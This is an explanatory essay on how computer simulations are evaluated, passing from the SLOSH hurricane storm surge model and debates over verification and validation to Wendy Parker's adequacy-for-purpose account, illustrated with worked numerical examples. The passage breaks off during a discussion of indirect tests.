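# Adequacy for purpose: when a simulation deserves trust

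## What a simulation is, and why it cannot be judged by whether it is true

A computer simulation is a program that works out, step by step, how a mathematical model of some system behaves. Scientists first used simulations in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, and they now use them to study galaxies, epidemics, economies and the climate. Philosophers call the part of the world that a model represents the model's target. Simulations are most useful when scientists cannot experiment on the target, for instance because it lies in the future or is too large or dangerous.

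Every simulation contains assumptions that its builders know to be false, because they leave out some processes and replace complicated formulas with simple ones. If simulations were judged by whether they are true, even the good ones would fail. Philosophers of science have therefore proposed judging a model by whether it suits a particular use, a view called adequacy for purpose.

### Building a storm surge model

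A hurricane's winds push the sea ashore. The rise of water above the ordinary tide, called the storm surge, typically lasts several hours and affects about a hundred miles of coast. Hurricane Camille raised the sea by about 24 feet near Gulfport, Mississippi, in 1969. Forecasters need to know the height early enough for people to evacuate, and hurricanes are too rare for them to predict it statistically from past cases. The US National Weather Service therefore built a simulation called SLOSH, short for Sea, Lake, and Overland Surges from Hurricanes. Its developers, Chester Jelesnianski, Jye Chen and Wilson Shaffer, explain how it works in the agency's *SLOSH* (1992).

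They begin with governing equations, which come from physics. Newton's laws, applied to a layer of water that is shallow compared with its width, yield the shallow water equations. Let h be the height of the water above a reference level, and let U and V be the flow eastward and northward through each metre of width. One equation expresses the conservation of water:

∂h/∂t = −(∂U/∂x + ∂V/∂y)

The water at a place rises as fast as inflow exceeds outflow. Two more equations govern the flow itself. In simplified form, the one for U is:

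∂U/∂t = −g(D + h) ∂h/∂x + fV + wind stress − bottom friction

Here g is the strength of gravity, D is the depth of the undisturbed water and f is a factor for the Earth's rotation. The wind drives the water, the slope of the surface pushes it back, the Earth's rotation turns it and the seabed slows it. SLOSH already omits some terms, including advection, the carrying of momentum by the moving water.

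Nobody can solve these equations with pen and paper for a real coastline, so the modellers replace them with arithmetic. They lay a grid over the area, store a water height at the centre of each square and a flow at each corner, and use differences between neighbouring points in place of the rates of change. Suppose a square is 1,600 metres wide, and each second 4 cubic metres of water enter through each metre of its western side and 2 leave through each metre of its eastern side. The water then rises by (4 − 2)/1,600 metres a second, or 7.5 centimetres a minute. The computer does this calculation for every square, then repeats the process from the new heights and flows. It adds squares to the calculation as the flood reaches them and removes them as the water recedes.

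Each grid square has a single water height, and a channel narrower than the square disappears. Modellers represent processes too small or too complex to compute directly with simplified formulas, a method called parameterisation. SLOSH has such formulas for channels, for gaps in barriers and for surge running up rivers. The most important one gives the force of the wind on the water as a fixed number times the square of the wind speed. In reality that number probably varies with the wind speed, the storm and the shape of the coast, but *The Role of the SLOSH Model in NWS Storm Surge Forecasting* (2009) explains that the winds around a hurricane are too hard to forecast to justify a more detailed formula. SLOSH also calculates the wind speed itself, which at a distance r from the storm's centre is V × 2Rr/(R² + r²), where V is the storm's maximum wind speed and R is the distance at which it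 occurs. SLOSH corrects this for the storm's own movement, but the winds in a real hurricane vary less smoothly than the formula assumes.

Theory does not supply the fixed number for the wind's grip, so the modellers found it by tuning, which means adjusting a model's uncertain settings until its results match chosen observations. Using SPLASH, the predecessor of SLOSH, they compared computed and observed surges for 43 past storms and chose one value for all of them, which left a standard error of 1.6 feet. The National Weather Service team calls it dangerous to fit the number to each storm separately, because doing so produces an excellent match for that storm but no assurance about the next.

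Someone then has to interpret the output. SLOSH computes the height of still water, without waves. The 1992 version leaves out rain and normal river flow, and adds the tide only afterwards. Forecasters enter the storm's track, pressure and size, so an error in the track causes an error in the computed surge. The National Hurricane Center advises readers to allow 20 per cent either way, so for a computed peak of 10 feet they should expect an observed peak of 8 to 12 feet.

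The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives a narrow and a broad definition of simulation. In the narrow sense, a simulation is only the step-by-step arithmetic. In the broad sense, it also includes choosing the model, interpreting the results and justifying the conclusions people draw from them. Questions of trust concern the broad sense, because a decision such as an evacuation order depends on all of these steps.

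### Verification and validation

A simulation can be wrong because the program solves its equations incorrectly or because the equations describe the world inaccurately. Verification checks for the first kind of error, and validation checks for the second by comparing the results with the system being simulated.

To verify a simulation, modellers compare the program with an exact solution in a simple case that has one, or refine the grid and check whether the answer changes. The SLOSH team simulated storms over Lake Pontchartrain, in Louisiana, on a coarse grid and on one with finer spacing in the area of interest, and the computed surges differed little. For validation, they compared SLOSH with 570 observations of past surges in nine coastal basins. Its errors for significant surges were mostly within 20 per cent. These were hindcasts, simulations of past events, and the team had reconstructed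 each storm's track as precisely as the records allowed. They warn that errors in a live forecast can be much larger.

Confusingly, the SLOSH team calls this comparison "verification". Usage varies across the sciences, and so do opinions about what is achievable. Rykiel (1996) found in *Testing ecological models* that some authors considered validation essential and others thought it impossible.

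In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss use the distinction between verification and validation to argue against the idea that simulation needs a new theory of knowledge. They say verification is a mathematical problem, while validation is the problem scientists have always faced when they use a simplified model. Their example is a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. A student can solve the equation by hand if the hinge is locked, but only a computer can trace the motion once the hinge swings freely. The symbols stand for the same angle, position and momentum in both cases, so the model relates to the pendulum in the same way.

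Frigg and Reiss do concede one point. When a model solved by hand fails to fit the data and the algebra is correct, the assumptions must be wrong. When a computed model fails, either the assumptions or the algorithm may be wrong, and often nobody can test them separately. Even a good fit can mislead, because an error in one may offset an error in the other, which makes it risky to use the model in a new domain. Eric Winsberg, the philosopher whose claims of novelty they were criticising, replied that only simulation combines the features they had found separately elsewhere. This dispute matters little to someone deciding whether to trust SLOSH, because the problem is still unsolved even if Frigg and Reiss are right that it is older than computers.

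### What a good fit proves

In the early 1990s regulators were using simulations to decide questions such as whether nuclear waste would stay put under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Official definitions described a validated model as one that reflects how the real world behaves. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, objected that no test could establish that a model does this. By "verification" they meant proof that a model is true, which takes much more than correct arithmetic.

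They argue that this kind of proof is possible only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where nothing from outside can interfere. Models of nature are open. Their inputs are estimates, their grids average away detail, and the observations used to check them depend on their own assumptions. SLOSH is open in this sense. Much of the evidence for high surges consists of water marks inside buildings, and marks within a few residential blocks often differ by more than 20 per cent, which is as large as the error SLOSH's builders claim for it.

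Even a good match does not show that a model is right. The argument "if the model is right, the water will reach ten feet; it reached ten feet; so the model is right" commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since other models may give ten feet too. During the development of SLOSH, its builders first ran SPLASH with no friction at the seabed, and it reproduced the peak surges of three storms at Atlantic City to within a foot. Adding friction barely changed the peaks, so checking them alone could not have distinguished the two versions. Only the smaller waves that followed each storm showed that the frictionless version was wrong.

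Errors can also cancel. If the SLOSH modellers set the friction on the wind too high, the simulated winds weaken, but they also turn more sharply toward the storm's centre and pile up more water there. In one test, two wind fields whose force on the water differed by about half produced surges on the open coast only 17 per cent apart. The SLOSH team knew about this cancellation and designed for it, but Oreskes and colleagues worry about cancellations that nobody has noticed.

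Oreskes and colleagues criticise tuning most strongly. Some hydrologists would split their data, tune the model on one half, test it on the other and declare it verified. The model usually failed to match the second half, so the modellers tuned it again, and the test became part of the tuning. Oreskes and colleagues call the resulting agreement "forced empirical adequacy", because the modellers have made the model fit the observations. A model tuned this way may not fit later observations. The paper cites a review of five groundwater studies in which researchers returned years later to compare the forecasts with what had happened, and none of the models had predicted accurately.

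In their view, a model can still be confirmed, but only ever partially, and confirmation grows with the number and variety of observations that match it. They conclude that models serve mainly as guides to further study.

The logical part of this case applies to every general claim about nature, as Oreskes and colleagues say, so it proves less about simulations than it seems to. A forecaster cannot use it to tell a good surge model from a bad one. The points about tuning and changing conditions are more useful. They identify kinds of agreement that deserve little weight and give a reason to prefer one drag value for all storms, as in SLOSH, over a value fitted to each.

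### Confirming a model that everyone knows to be false

The philosopher Wendy Parker shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks that the term "confirmation" still invites it. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, points out that on some accounts a model is an object or structure, which cannot be true or false. If it is a large hypothesis about the target, scientists usually know it is false before they start, so its probability starts at zero and no evidence can raise it. Nobody at the National Weather Service believes that hurricanes follow SLOSH's formula for the wind, so no number of matching water marks could make it reasonable to believe the whole model.

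I think her practical objection is the stronger one for SLOSH, because saying that "the model" has been confirmed lends credibility to everything it produces.

Suppose an engineer learns that 570 observations have confirmed SLOSH and then uses its wind speeds to decide how strong a roof must be. Those wind speeds often disagree with measurements. The National Weather Service team built the wind formula to drive the water and says it was never meant to forecast surface winds accurately. SLOSH's success with water heights gives the engineer no reason to trust its winds.

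Parker thinks the habit of confirming whole models reflects an ideal that the philosopher Paul Teller named the "perfect model model". On this view, a model's quality depends only on how accurately and completely it represents its target, and the best conceivable model would do so perfectly. Every omission then counts as a defect, even one that nobody yet has the resources to fix.

SLOSH does not fit this ideal well. Tides affect the depth of the water, but the 1992 version does not compute them together with the surge. A small error in the forecast time of landfall would pair the surge with the wrong stage of the tide and spoil the result, so the modellers judged the less complete model more useful. Parker adds that scientists sometimes misrepresent a target on purpose, for example by removing a process from a simulation to find out how much it contributes.

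The fuller model would probably do better if the forecast of the track were perfect, so a defender of the ideal can blame the forecast. Accuracy does matter. If SLOSH predicts surges reliably, part of the reason must be that it gets the main forces on the water about right. But forecasters do not have a perfect track, and the ideal doesn't help them decide which inaccuracies are acceptable.

Parker lists several things scientists could test instead of a model's truth. They could test whether the model resembles its target in stated respects and to a stated degree. They could test a single assumption whose approximate truth is still in doubt, such as a constant wind drag coefficient. Or they could test whether the model is adequate for a purpose, such as predicting whether the surge at particular places on the coast will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours.

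Oreskes and colleagues had already considered and distrusted a version of the last proposal. Analysts working on Yucca Mountain had suggested that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, which in their case was compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this assumes the regulations are adequate. Their objection does not refute the proposal, but it shows how much the proposal depends on the stated purpose. Before anyone can test whether SLOSH is adequate, they have to specify what it should be adequate for and who will use it.

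## What it means for a model to be adequate for a purpose

In Parker's account, a purpose is a goal. Some goals concern knowledge, such as predicting a storm surge or explaining how a drug acts on the brain. Others are practical, such as protecting a population from floods, and for these the model usually supplies knowledge that people act on. Parker's main example from working science is a study by Haasnoot and colleagues (2014) of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The team's ultimate goal was good flood protection and a secure supply of fresh water. The model's narrower purpose was to predict roughly what different water policies would lead to.

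People who disagree about what an explanation is will also disagree about whether a model has explained the drug's action, so an evaluator must first settle what would count as success. A goal can also restrict how someone may reach it. For example, a forecaster might want to be right about the surge for roughly the right reasons, by accounting for the main things that determine it, in which case a lucky guess would not achieve the goal.

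### Success on one occasion, and reliability

Parker gives two definitions. In both, M is a tool, such as a model, and P is a purpose.

- **Adequacy in an instance:** M is adequate for P in instance I if and only if its use on that occasion "results in the achievement of purpose P".
- **Adequacy in a context:** M is adequate for P in context C if and only if, in uses of type C, "purpose P is very likely to be achieved".

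Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950, and she correctly concludes that they did. Her model was adequate in that instance, even if the same procedure would usually give her wrong answers about other changes in the climate.

A model is adequate in a context of use if using it there would very likely achieve the purpose. A context consists of a type of user, a method and a range of circumstances. Because the definition concerns what would happen, a model can be adequate in a context where nobody ever uses it. Parker puts no number on "very likely". The required probability can rise with the importance of the goal, and she takes no position on whether it is a long-run frequency or some other kind of tendency.

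An official deciding whether to evacuate a town before a storm wants to know whether the model is adequate in this instance, but nobody can know that until the storm has passed. Beforehand, the official can only have evidence that forecasts of this type usually succeed.

A model is either adequate for a purpose or not. Parker adds the idea of fitness for goals that people can achieve to a greater or lesser extent. She ranks the possible achievements from the minimum acceptable to the most desired, and a model is fitter the higher the level it is adequate for. Suppose forecasters would accept errors of up to 20 per cent in the height of a surge but would prefer 10 or 5. A model that very probably keeps within 10 per cent is then fitter than one that very probably keeps within 20 but no closer. The comparison needs a single ranking. If one model is more accurate and another gives its answer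 a day earlier, someone has to decide how much accuracy a day is worth before either can be called fitter.

### A storm surge forecast, with one element changed at a time

Parker illustrates adequacy in a context with a storm surge model like SLOSH. The elements of her example are these:

- **Target:** the surge along the US coast when a hurricane is nearby.
- **User:** forecasters at the National Hurricane Center.
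- **Method:** their established procedure for making predictions with the model.
- **Circumstances:** the usual ones, with working computers and a climate like today's.
- **Goal:** to predict correctly whether the surge at particular places will pass set hazardous levels during the next 48 hours.

Judging whether a model is adequate requires deciding what success rate counts as "very likely." Suppose, using made-up figures, that forecasters must be right 95 times in 100 and would be right 97 times with this model. The model is then adequate. If the National Hurricane Center raises the requirement to 99 because it decides that lives depend on the answer, the same model used by the same forecasters is inadequate.

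Adequacy can also change with the method, even if the requirement stays at 95. Suppose the forecasters lose access to the newest prediction of the storm's track and work from yesterday's. SLOSH depends heavily on the track, so their success rate might drop to 85, which would make the model inadequate for them until they get the newer predictions back.

The same model output can be adequate for one user and inadequate for another. The storm surge model SLOSH gives the height of the water above a reference level, so a surge of 10 feet puts 4 feet of water in a street that lies 6 feet above that level. Forecasters know this, but a resident who takes the 10 feet to be the depth in the street will often misjudge the danger.

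A storm surge model may be adequate for predicting whether water will pass a hazardous level in places where the computed surge is far from that level, and inadequate where it is close. The National Hurricane Center allows for an error of 20 per cent, so a computed surge of 15 feet represents a range of 12 to 18 feet. If the hazardous level is 10 feet, the forecaster can safely say that the water will pass it. A computed surge of 11 feet represents a range of 8.8 to 13.2 feet, so the forecaster can't tell.

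A high success rate can also be misleading. Suppose the surge passes the hazardous level in only 3 of every 100 forecasts. A program that always answers "no" is then right 97 times in 100, so it counts as adequate for the goal as stated, even though it misses every dangerous surge. The goal is incomplete because forecasters also want to catch those surges. They could set separate success rates for surges that pass the level and those that do not, or require correct answers for roughly the right reasons. Parker's definition gives sensible results only when the purpose is specified carefully.

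### The problem space

Parker argues that, to be adequate for a purpose, a model must jointly suit the target, user, method, circumstances and goal. She calls these the dimensions of a problem space, and an adequate model is a solution within it.

Her examples of misfit show how a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with its target:

- **Circumstances:** a physical model built for teaching is so sensitive that vibrations in the room disrupt it.
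- **Users:** a set of equations is very accurate but so complex that the people using it cannot pick out what explains the phenomenon.
- **Method:** a computer model contains a simplification that amplifies common errors in the estimated starting conditions, so its predictions are too inaccurate.

Someone with a better way of estimating the starting conditions might use that last model successfully.

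A more realistic model can be less adequate for a purpose when its inputs are uncertain. Suppose forecasters can predict a storm surge with either of two wind formulas. The simple one gives an error of about 2 feet, however well they know the storm's size. The more realistic one would be exact if they knew the size exactly, but every 1 per cent of error in the size adds 0.3 feet of error to the predicted surge. If their estimates of the size are off by 10 per cent, the realistic formula gives an error of 3 feet and the simple one is better. If new instruments cut the error in the size to 5 per cent, the realistic formula gives an error of 1.5 feet and becomes the better choice.

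Haasnoot and colleagues needed a fast model of the Rhine delta because they wanted to compare many possible policies up to the end of the century within a five-year decision programme. They also valued the model for being transparent and easy to adapt, because they meant to explore the options with the people affected. They compared it with the more complex models they had.

A problem space usually has more than one solution. Parker imagines two scientists who want to know whether a new drug relieves certain symptoms better than an existing one. One tests the new drug on animals, and the other simulates how its molecules bind. The animals and the simulation may both be adequate models, although they have almost nothing in common.

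### Where the idea came from

Scientists were using the idea before philosophers analysed it. Parker traces it back at least to Hal Caswell's *The Validation Problem* (1976), a chapter in a volume on simulation in ecology. In *What is an Adequate Model?* (1983), Weil objected to judging every model by how closely its output correlates with historical data, because that standard ignores the context in which people use the model, and looked to decision theory for an alternative. By 2007 a committee of the National Academies in the United States was describing models for environmental regulation as tools designed for a task.

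In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), the philosopher Parker proposed that scientists should try to confirm that climate models are adequate for particular purposes, instead of trying to confirm the models themselves. One such purpose would be predicting whether the world will warm by more than 2°C by 2100 under a given emission scenario. She wrote that this change, which "may sound trivial", makes evaluation considerably more complicated. Parker cites Anna Alexandrova's *Adequacy-for-Purpose: The Best Deal a Model Can Get* (2010) for the point that the purposes of models are often narrow and local.

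Adrian Currie took the comparison with tools further in *From Models-as-Fictions to Models-as-Tools* (2018). He pointed out that engineers sometimes use a model to design something that does not exist yet, so it is unclear what the model should resemble. The model only has to produce the outputs the designers need.

Later work has extended the account beyond models. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, apply it to data. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, use it to bring goals other than knowledge into scientific assessment. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that the standard can fail when the people who generate data are not the people who use them.

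### Judging a model by its similarity to the target

The best-developed rival view does not require a model to be true, but still judges it by comparison with the target. The philosopher Ronald Giere proposed testing whether a model is similar to the world in stated respects and to a stated degree. Everything resembles everything else in some way, so the proposal needs a principle for choosing the respects. Another philosopher, Michael Weisberg, tried to supply one with a formula. Jacquart (2016) explains and criticises this formula in *Similarity, Adequacy, and Purpose*.

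Weisberg begins with a list of the features that matter for the scientist's question. He divides them into attributes, such as how high the water rises, and mechanisms, such as the push of the wind. If Ma and Mm are the model's attributes and mechanisms, and Ta and Tm are the target's, the similarity of model m to target t is:

S(m,t) = shared / (shared + model only + target only)

- shared = θf(Ma ∩ Ta) + ρf(Mm ∩ Tm)
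- model only = αf(Ma − Ta) + βf(Mm − Tm)
- target only = γf(Ta − Ma) + δf(Tm − Mm)

The function f gives each feature a weight, and the Greek letters set how much each kind of match or mismatch counts. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose every feature on a shortened list for SLOSH has a weight of 1. The model shares five features with a real surge: the peak height, the push of the wind, the slope of the water, the drag of the seabed and the Earth's rotation. Only the model has a perfectly smooth wind field, and only the real surge has waves and rain. The score is 5/8, or about 0.63. Someone forecasting for the open coast might consider rain irrelevant and give it no weight, which raises the score to 5/7, or 0.71. Someone forecasting far up a river might give rain a weight of 4, which lowers the score to 5/11, or 0.45.

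In the similarity view, the purpose therefore affects the weights, and it must also guide the choice of how high a score is high enough. Jacquart notes that Weisberg never computes a score for an actual model. She doubts that modellers could obtain such scores in practice and warns that a single number would hide the judgments behind it. She would keep the formula as a checklist that makes modellers state what they included and why. That seems the right use for it, because two modellers who disagree over a score can only make progress by going back to the checklist.

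### Doing without empirical adequacy

Adequacy for purpose is different from empirical adequacy. A theory or model is empirically adequate when most of its claims about observable things, or the central ones, are at least approximately correct. Many philosophers treat this as a minimum requirement and consider other virtues, such as simplicity, only after it is met. Bas van Fraassen holds that science aims at empirical adequacy and does not have to aim at truth.

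Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, see no reason to require that a model get most observable facts right unless the goal is a true theory. They treat acceptance as always being for some purpose, as Parker treats adequacy. If you need to cut bread, they argue, it is foolish to buy a Swiss Army knife that costs more than a bread knife and cuts bread less well. Similarly, insisting on a model that gets most observable facts right may exclude the one that does the wanted job best. The storm surge model SLOSH partly supports their argument. Its surface winds are often wrong, but a forecaster who rejected it for that reason would lose a useful guide to water heights.

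But the forecaster needs the heights to be right. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright accept that a job can require getting something right, though they argue that it rarely requires getting most things right. Their argument is more distinctive when the goal is understanding, because a model can capture some of the important causes of a phenomenon, and so provide a degree of understanding, even if many of its predictions are false.

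Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright see one good reason to insist on empirical adequacy. Theories that are right about everything observable would spare scientists from asking which theory suits which prediction, just as a shop that reliably sells everything would spare a shopper from thinking about where to buy things. But they think insisting on such theories takes too much effort, like driving hundreds of miles to that shop for every purchase. The effort is less excessive for people who can't foresee which questions they will have to answer, since they don't know which more limited theory they will need.

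### Whether adequacy explains success

A model is adequate in an instance if it leads to success in that instance, so this kind of adequacy can't explain why a forecast proved correct. Adequacy in a context means that forecasts of a certain type made with the model usually succeed. This gives us a reason to expect the next forecast of that type to succeed, but it doesn't explain why such forecasts succeed.

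Parker's earlier definitions partly explained why an adequate model succeeds. In a footnote to her 2009 paper, which Jacquart quotes, she wrote that it succeeds because it is similar enough to its target in the relevant respects. In 2011 she wrote more generally that an adequate model must have properties that make it suitable, so a single accurate prediction would not be enough. Her 2020 definitions don't include this requirement. She now argues that a model could hardly be reliable across a wide range of uses by luck, so it presumably has features that help it succeed. The 2020 definitions therefore allow for models that work because their errors cancel, but people have to find out separately why a model works.

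Jacquart thinks that showing a model is adequate for one use does not justify extending it to another, and that only the model's similarity to its target can. Her main case is a dispute among astronomers. The standard model of how large structures formed in the universe implies that about 84 per cent of the universe's mass is dark matter, which nobody has seen. A rival approach called MOND modifies Newton's dynamics and needs no dark matter. Jacquart judges that both succeed within their own domains but conflict when astronomers extend them further. Both can be adequate for separate uses, but they cannot both be right about what the universe contains, and it matters to an astronomer entering a new domain which one is right.

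A model's similarity to its target need not fully explain why it works. On the open coast, SLOSH predicts surges fairly accurately even when its winds are too weak, because its builders designed it so that the errors cancel. Since they know why the errors cancel there, they can ask whether the errors would also cancel elsewhere. To extend a model to new cases, people need an explanation of why it has worked, and similarity is usually a large part of that explanation.

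### Four worries and Parker's replies

An evaluator who has to consider target, user, method, circumstances and goal together may seldom reach a conclusion. Joel Katzav made this complaint about climate models and proposed asking only whether their results are "real possibilities", which Parker recasts as adequacy for an easier purpose. More generally, when nobody can tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, she recommends looking for evidence that it is adequate for a related, easier purpose that is still of interest. If that fails too, she says, people are simply left with the uncertainty.

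This is a fair defence, since no other standard would supply the missing evidence. But the easier purpose may be much less useful. Someone choosing the height of a sea wall learns less from hearing that a 12-foot surge is possible than from hearing how probable it is. The 2022 conference paper *simulation and adequacy for purpose* suggests instead using a suitable collection of models where no single one suffices. Parker's definitions allow this, because the tool can be a set of models. But they don't help anyone choose the set, because they require it to be reliable without explaining what would make it so.

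Another worry is that the account suits applied science but not scientists who simply want to represent something accurately. Parker replies that accurate representation can itself be the purpose. The reply works, but for this purpose "adequate" just means "accurate", so someone who thinks models should aim for perfect representation can adopt Parker's vocabulary without changing her mind. She and Parker would still disagree about whether any other purpose matters, and the practice of forecasters and engineers suggests that many do.

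The account may also seem to blame models unfairly, since it calls a highly accurate model inadequate when it fails because its users are confused or its input data are poor. Parker answers that the model is inadequate only for those uses and may be adequate for many others. She also notes that it is always the user, never the tool, who achieves the purpose. Scientists often want to know whether a model will work with the imperfect methods they have, and if it won't, the best remedy may be to improve the methods.

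That answers the charge of unfairness, but calling a model "inadequate in this context" doesn't identify which part of the arrangement failed. The resident who misread the surge height and the forecasters who had yesterday's track both had an inadequate model, but they needed different remedies. People find the cause by changing one element and seeing whether the result improves.

A remaining objection is that the account hides the value of accuracy by treating it as one useful feature among others, alongside speed and ease of use. According to this objection, practical limits will fade as computers improve, and then only accuracy will matter. Parker agrees that accurate models are desirable for many purposes, but she doubts that every practical limit will fade, because human understanding will remain limited. She also says the account is meant for today's science. Today the wrong practical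 features can stop scientists from reaching a goal just as the wrong representation can.

Parker is right about a single, settled use. A model that takes a week to run is useless for a 48-hour forecast, however accurate it is. But accuracy, unlike speed, often gives us reason to believe a model's answer to a new question. Forecasters who use SLOSH next season as they did last season can rely largely on its record. If they use it on an unfamiliar coast, they need to know why it worked before, and much of the reason will be that it represents the main forces on the water accurately enough.

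## How a claim of adequacy is tested

The claim that a model is adequate for a purpose is a hypothesis, and evaluators can collect evidence for and against it. Parker describes evidence from the model's construction, the performance of its components, trials of the intended use and trials of other uses. Evaluators then have to combine all this evidence into a judgment.

In the Rhine delta, for example, the Dutch government had to plan for floods and droughts without knowing how much the climate would change. In *Anticipating change*, Haasnoot (2013) developed a method of planning "adaptation pathways", or sequences of policy actions, such as raising the dikes now and widening the river later if the sea rises past a certain level. In *Fit for purpose?*, Haasnoot, van Deursen and colleagues (2014) built a fast model with simplified physics to screen and rank such policies. They checked its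 accuracy with closed (yes-or-no) questions.

Some errors don't change a ranking. Suppose flood damage would be €100 million under policy A and €80 million under policy B. A model that overstates both by 30 per cent gives €130 million and €104 million, and still ranks B as better. A model that overstates only B by 30 per cent gives €100 million and €104 million, and wrongly ranks A as better. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the model's errors are similar across policies, which an average error doesn't show.

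### How the model is built

Evaluators can learn something about a model's adequacy from its construction, before they run it. Some climate models have a "slab" ocean, which has no currents or other internal motion, so anyone studying how ocean circulation will respond to greenhouse gases can reject them immediately. Evidence from construction can also be favourable. If a species of mouse shares certain biochemical pathways with humans and is easy to keep in the laboratory, researchers have some reason to think that it will show whether a drug works in people.

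Haasnoot and colleagues considered their model's speed and ease of use and checked that it included the relevant variables of the delta's water system.

This kind of evidence is better at ruling models out than at ruling them in, because a model can contain all the right processes and still combine them badly. The philosopher Kevin Kadowaki also doubts that it is a separate kind of evidence. In *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation* (2022), he argues that people can only know that a property helps a model succeed from some earlier test. For instance, researchers who value the mouse's biochemical pathways must be relying on earlier results with other drugs.

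### Why the parts cannot be judged alone

Engineers sometimes test each component of a simulation against requirements set in advance. They might require, for example, that a component's results stay within 5 per cent of the observed values. The Dutch team tested the component that distributes water around the delta. They simulated past years and checked whether the water levels it produced for a key group of lakes were on the correct side of the thresholds for serious damage.

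A component can fail such a test even when the whole model is adequate for its purpose. Suppose a river brings 100 cubic metres of water a second into a lake, and the same amount leaves through sluices. One component of the model overstates the inflow by 20 per cent, and another overstates the outflow by a constant 20 cubic metres a second, so both give 120. Both components would fail a test that allows a 5 per cent error, but the model gets the lake level right because the errors cancel. If the modellers correct only the inflow, the simulated lake starts to drain.

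These errors cancel only at the ordinary flow. In a drought, the real inflow and outflow might both fall to 50 cubic metres a second. The model then gives an inflow of 60 and an outflow of 70, so the simulated lake loses 10 cubic metres a second while the real lake's volume stays constant. After 100 days, a simulated lake of 1,000 square kilometres would be almost 9 centimetres too low. An evaluator who checked lake levels only in ordinary years would not have detected this problem.

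Parker calls this a kind of holism. Someone evaluating only how accurately a model represents its target can examine one aspect at a time, but someone evaluating its adequacy often can't, because an error in one place matters only if nothing elsewhere makes up for it. The correction may come from outside the model, as when weather forecasters adjust its output for known errors. In 2010, Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg named a related problem "fuzzy modularity". Programmers divide a large simulation into modules, but the modules affect one another as the program runs, so it is hard to trace the success or failure of the result to any one of them.

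Testing the components still helps to explain why a model succeeds. If the inflow, the outflow and the lake level all match observations, the model works because its errors are small. If only the lake level matches, the errors are cancelling, and the evaluator should ask under what conditions they would stop cancelling.

### Direct tests

In a direct test, the evaluator tries the model on a sample of its intended uses. Parker's example is a model meant to predict the power output of a set of wind turbines to a stated accuracy. The evaluator collects a sample of predictions made in the intended way and checks whether almost all of them were accurate enough.

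The size of the sample depends on the success rate that the evaluator wants to establish. If a model succeeds with probability R on each trial, it has a probability of Rⁿ of succeeding n times in a row. A model with a success rate of 95 per cent would therefore get through 59 trials without a failure slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. An evaluator who sees 59 successes and no failures can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model's success rate is at least 95 per cent. In general, if there are no failures, the number of trials must satisfy:

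n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

| Success rate to establish | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Even one failure makes the test longer. The evaluator then needs 93 trials to support a success rate of 95 per cent.

At a 95 per cent confidence level, a model whose success rate is below the required one would pass the test less than one time in twenty. The probability that a particular model is adequate also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand, so it need not be 95 per cent. The required success rate and the confidence level are both choices, and some regulators have rules about how much evidence a model needs.

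The trials must be drawn at random from the conditions in which the model will be used. Suppose the wind power model is accurate enough on 99 per cent of calm days but only 70 per cent of stormy ones, and one day in five is stormy. Its overall success rate is about 93 per cent, which is too low if the requirement is 95. In a random sample of 59 days, the model has less than a 2 per cent chance of passing every trial. If all 59 days are calm, the chance is 55 per cent.

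The trials must also be independent. Fifty-nine water marks from a single hurricane are closer to one trial of a storm surge model, because an error in the storm's track affects all of them. Rare events require more forecasts. If a dangerous surge occurs in 3 of every 100 forecasts, evaluators need about 2,000 forecasts to collect 59 dangerous surges.

Evaluators can also misjudge which cases are similar enough for success in one to be evidence about another. For example, an engineer can often replace the sine of an angle with the angle itself, measured in radians. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (Taylor, Louis and Mocko, 2025) uses this approximation to show that a model's accuracy depends on its inputs. The error is below 1 per cent for angles up to about 14 degrees, but it is 21 per cent at 60 degrees. No number of successful trials below 14 degrees would reveal the larger error.

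The engineer can avoid this mistake by looking up the sine, but scientists don't always know where the boundaries are. Kadowaki gives the example of Newton's laws of motion. Before Einstein, physicists didn't realise that objects moving at nearly the speed of light behave differently from slow ones, so they took evidence from slow objects to support Newton's laws at all speeds. A direct test is only as reliable as the evaluator's judgment that the untested cases resemble the tested ones.

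Sometimes people can't run a direct test or wouldn't want to. Directly testing a model that predicts where radioactive material will go after a leak at a nuclear reactor would mean waiting for a leak. Haasnoot and colleagues could not test their model directly because they used it to compare several climate scenarios up to the end of the century, and at most one of those scenarios will happen.

### Indirect tests

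In an indirect test, the evaluator checks the model on a different use and infers from the result whether it is adequate for the intended one. For example, to test a model meant to predict how a reactor leak would spread, the evaluator can simulate the spread of other materials in places where observations exist. The inference is weak if those places are flat and the reactor is among hills.

Haasnoot and colleagues changed features of the dikes in their model and checked whether flood damage fell by an amount that experts and stakeholders found plausible. This test could expose a gross mistake in the model, but not one that the experts shared. In an unfamiliar climate, the experts might also find the correct answer implausible.

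Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of new evidence, shows how much an indirect test can prove. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is adequate for predicting future floods. She then runs a hindcast of past floods. An adequate model would have a 90 per cent chance of matching the records, and an inadequate one would have a 20 per cent chance. If the hindcast matches, the probability that the model is adequate becomes:

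(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

Suppose that 50 out of 100 models are adequate, and that 45 of the adequate models and 10 of the inadequate ones match the records. Then 45 of the 55 matching models, or 82 per cent, are adequate.

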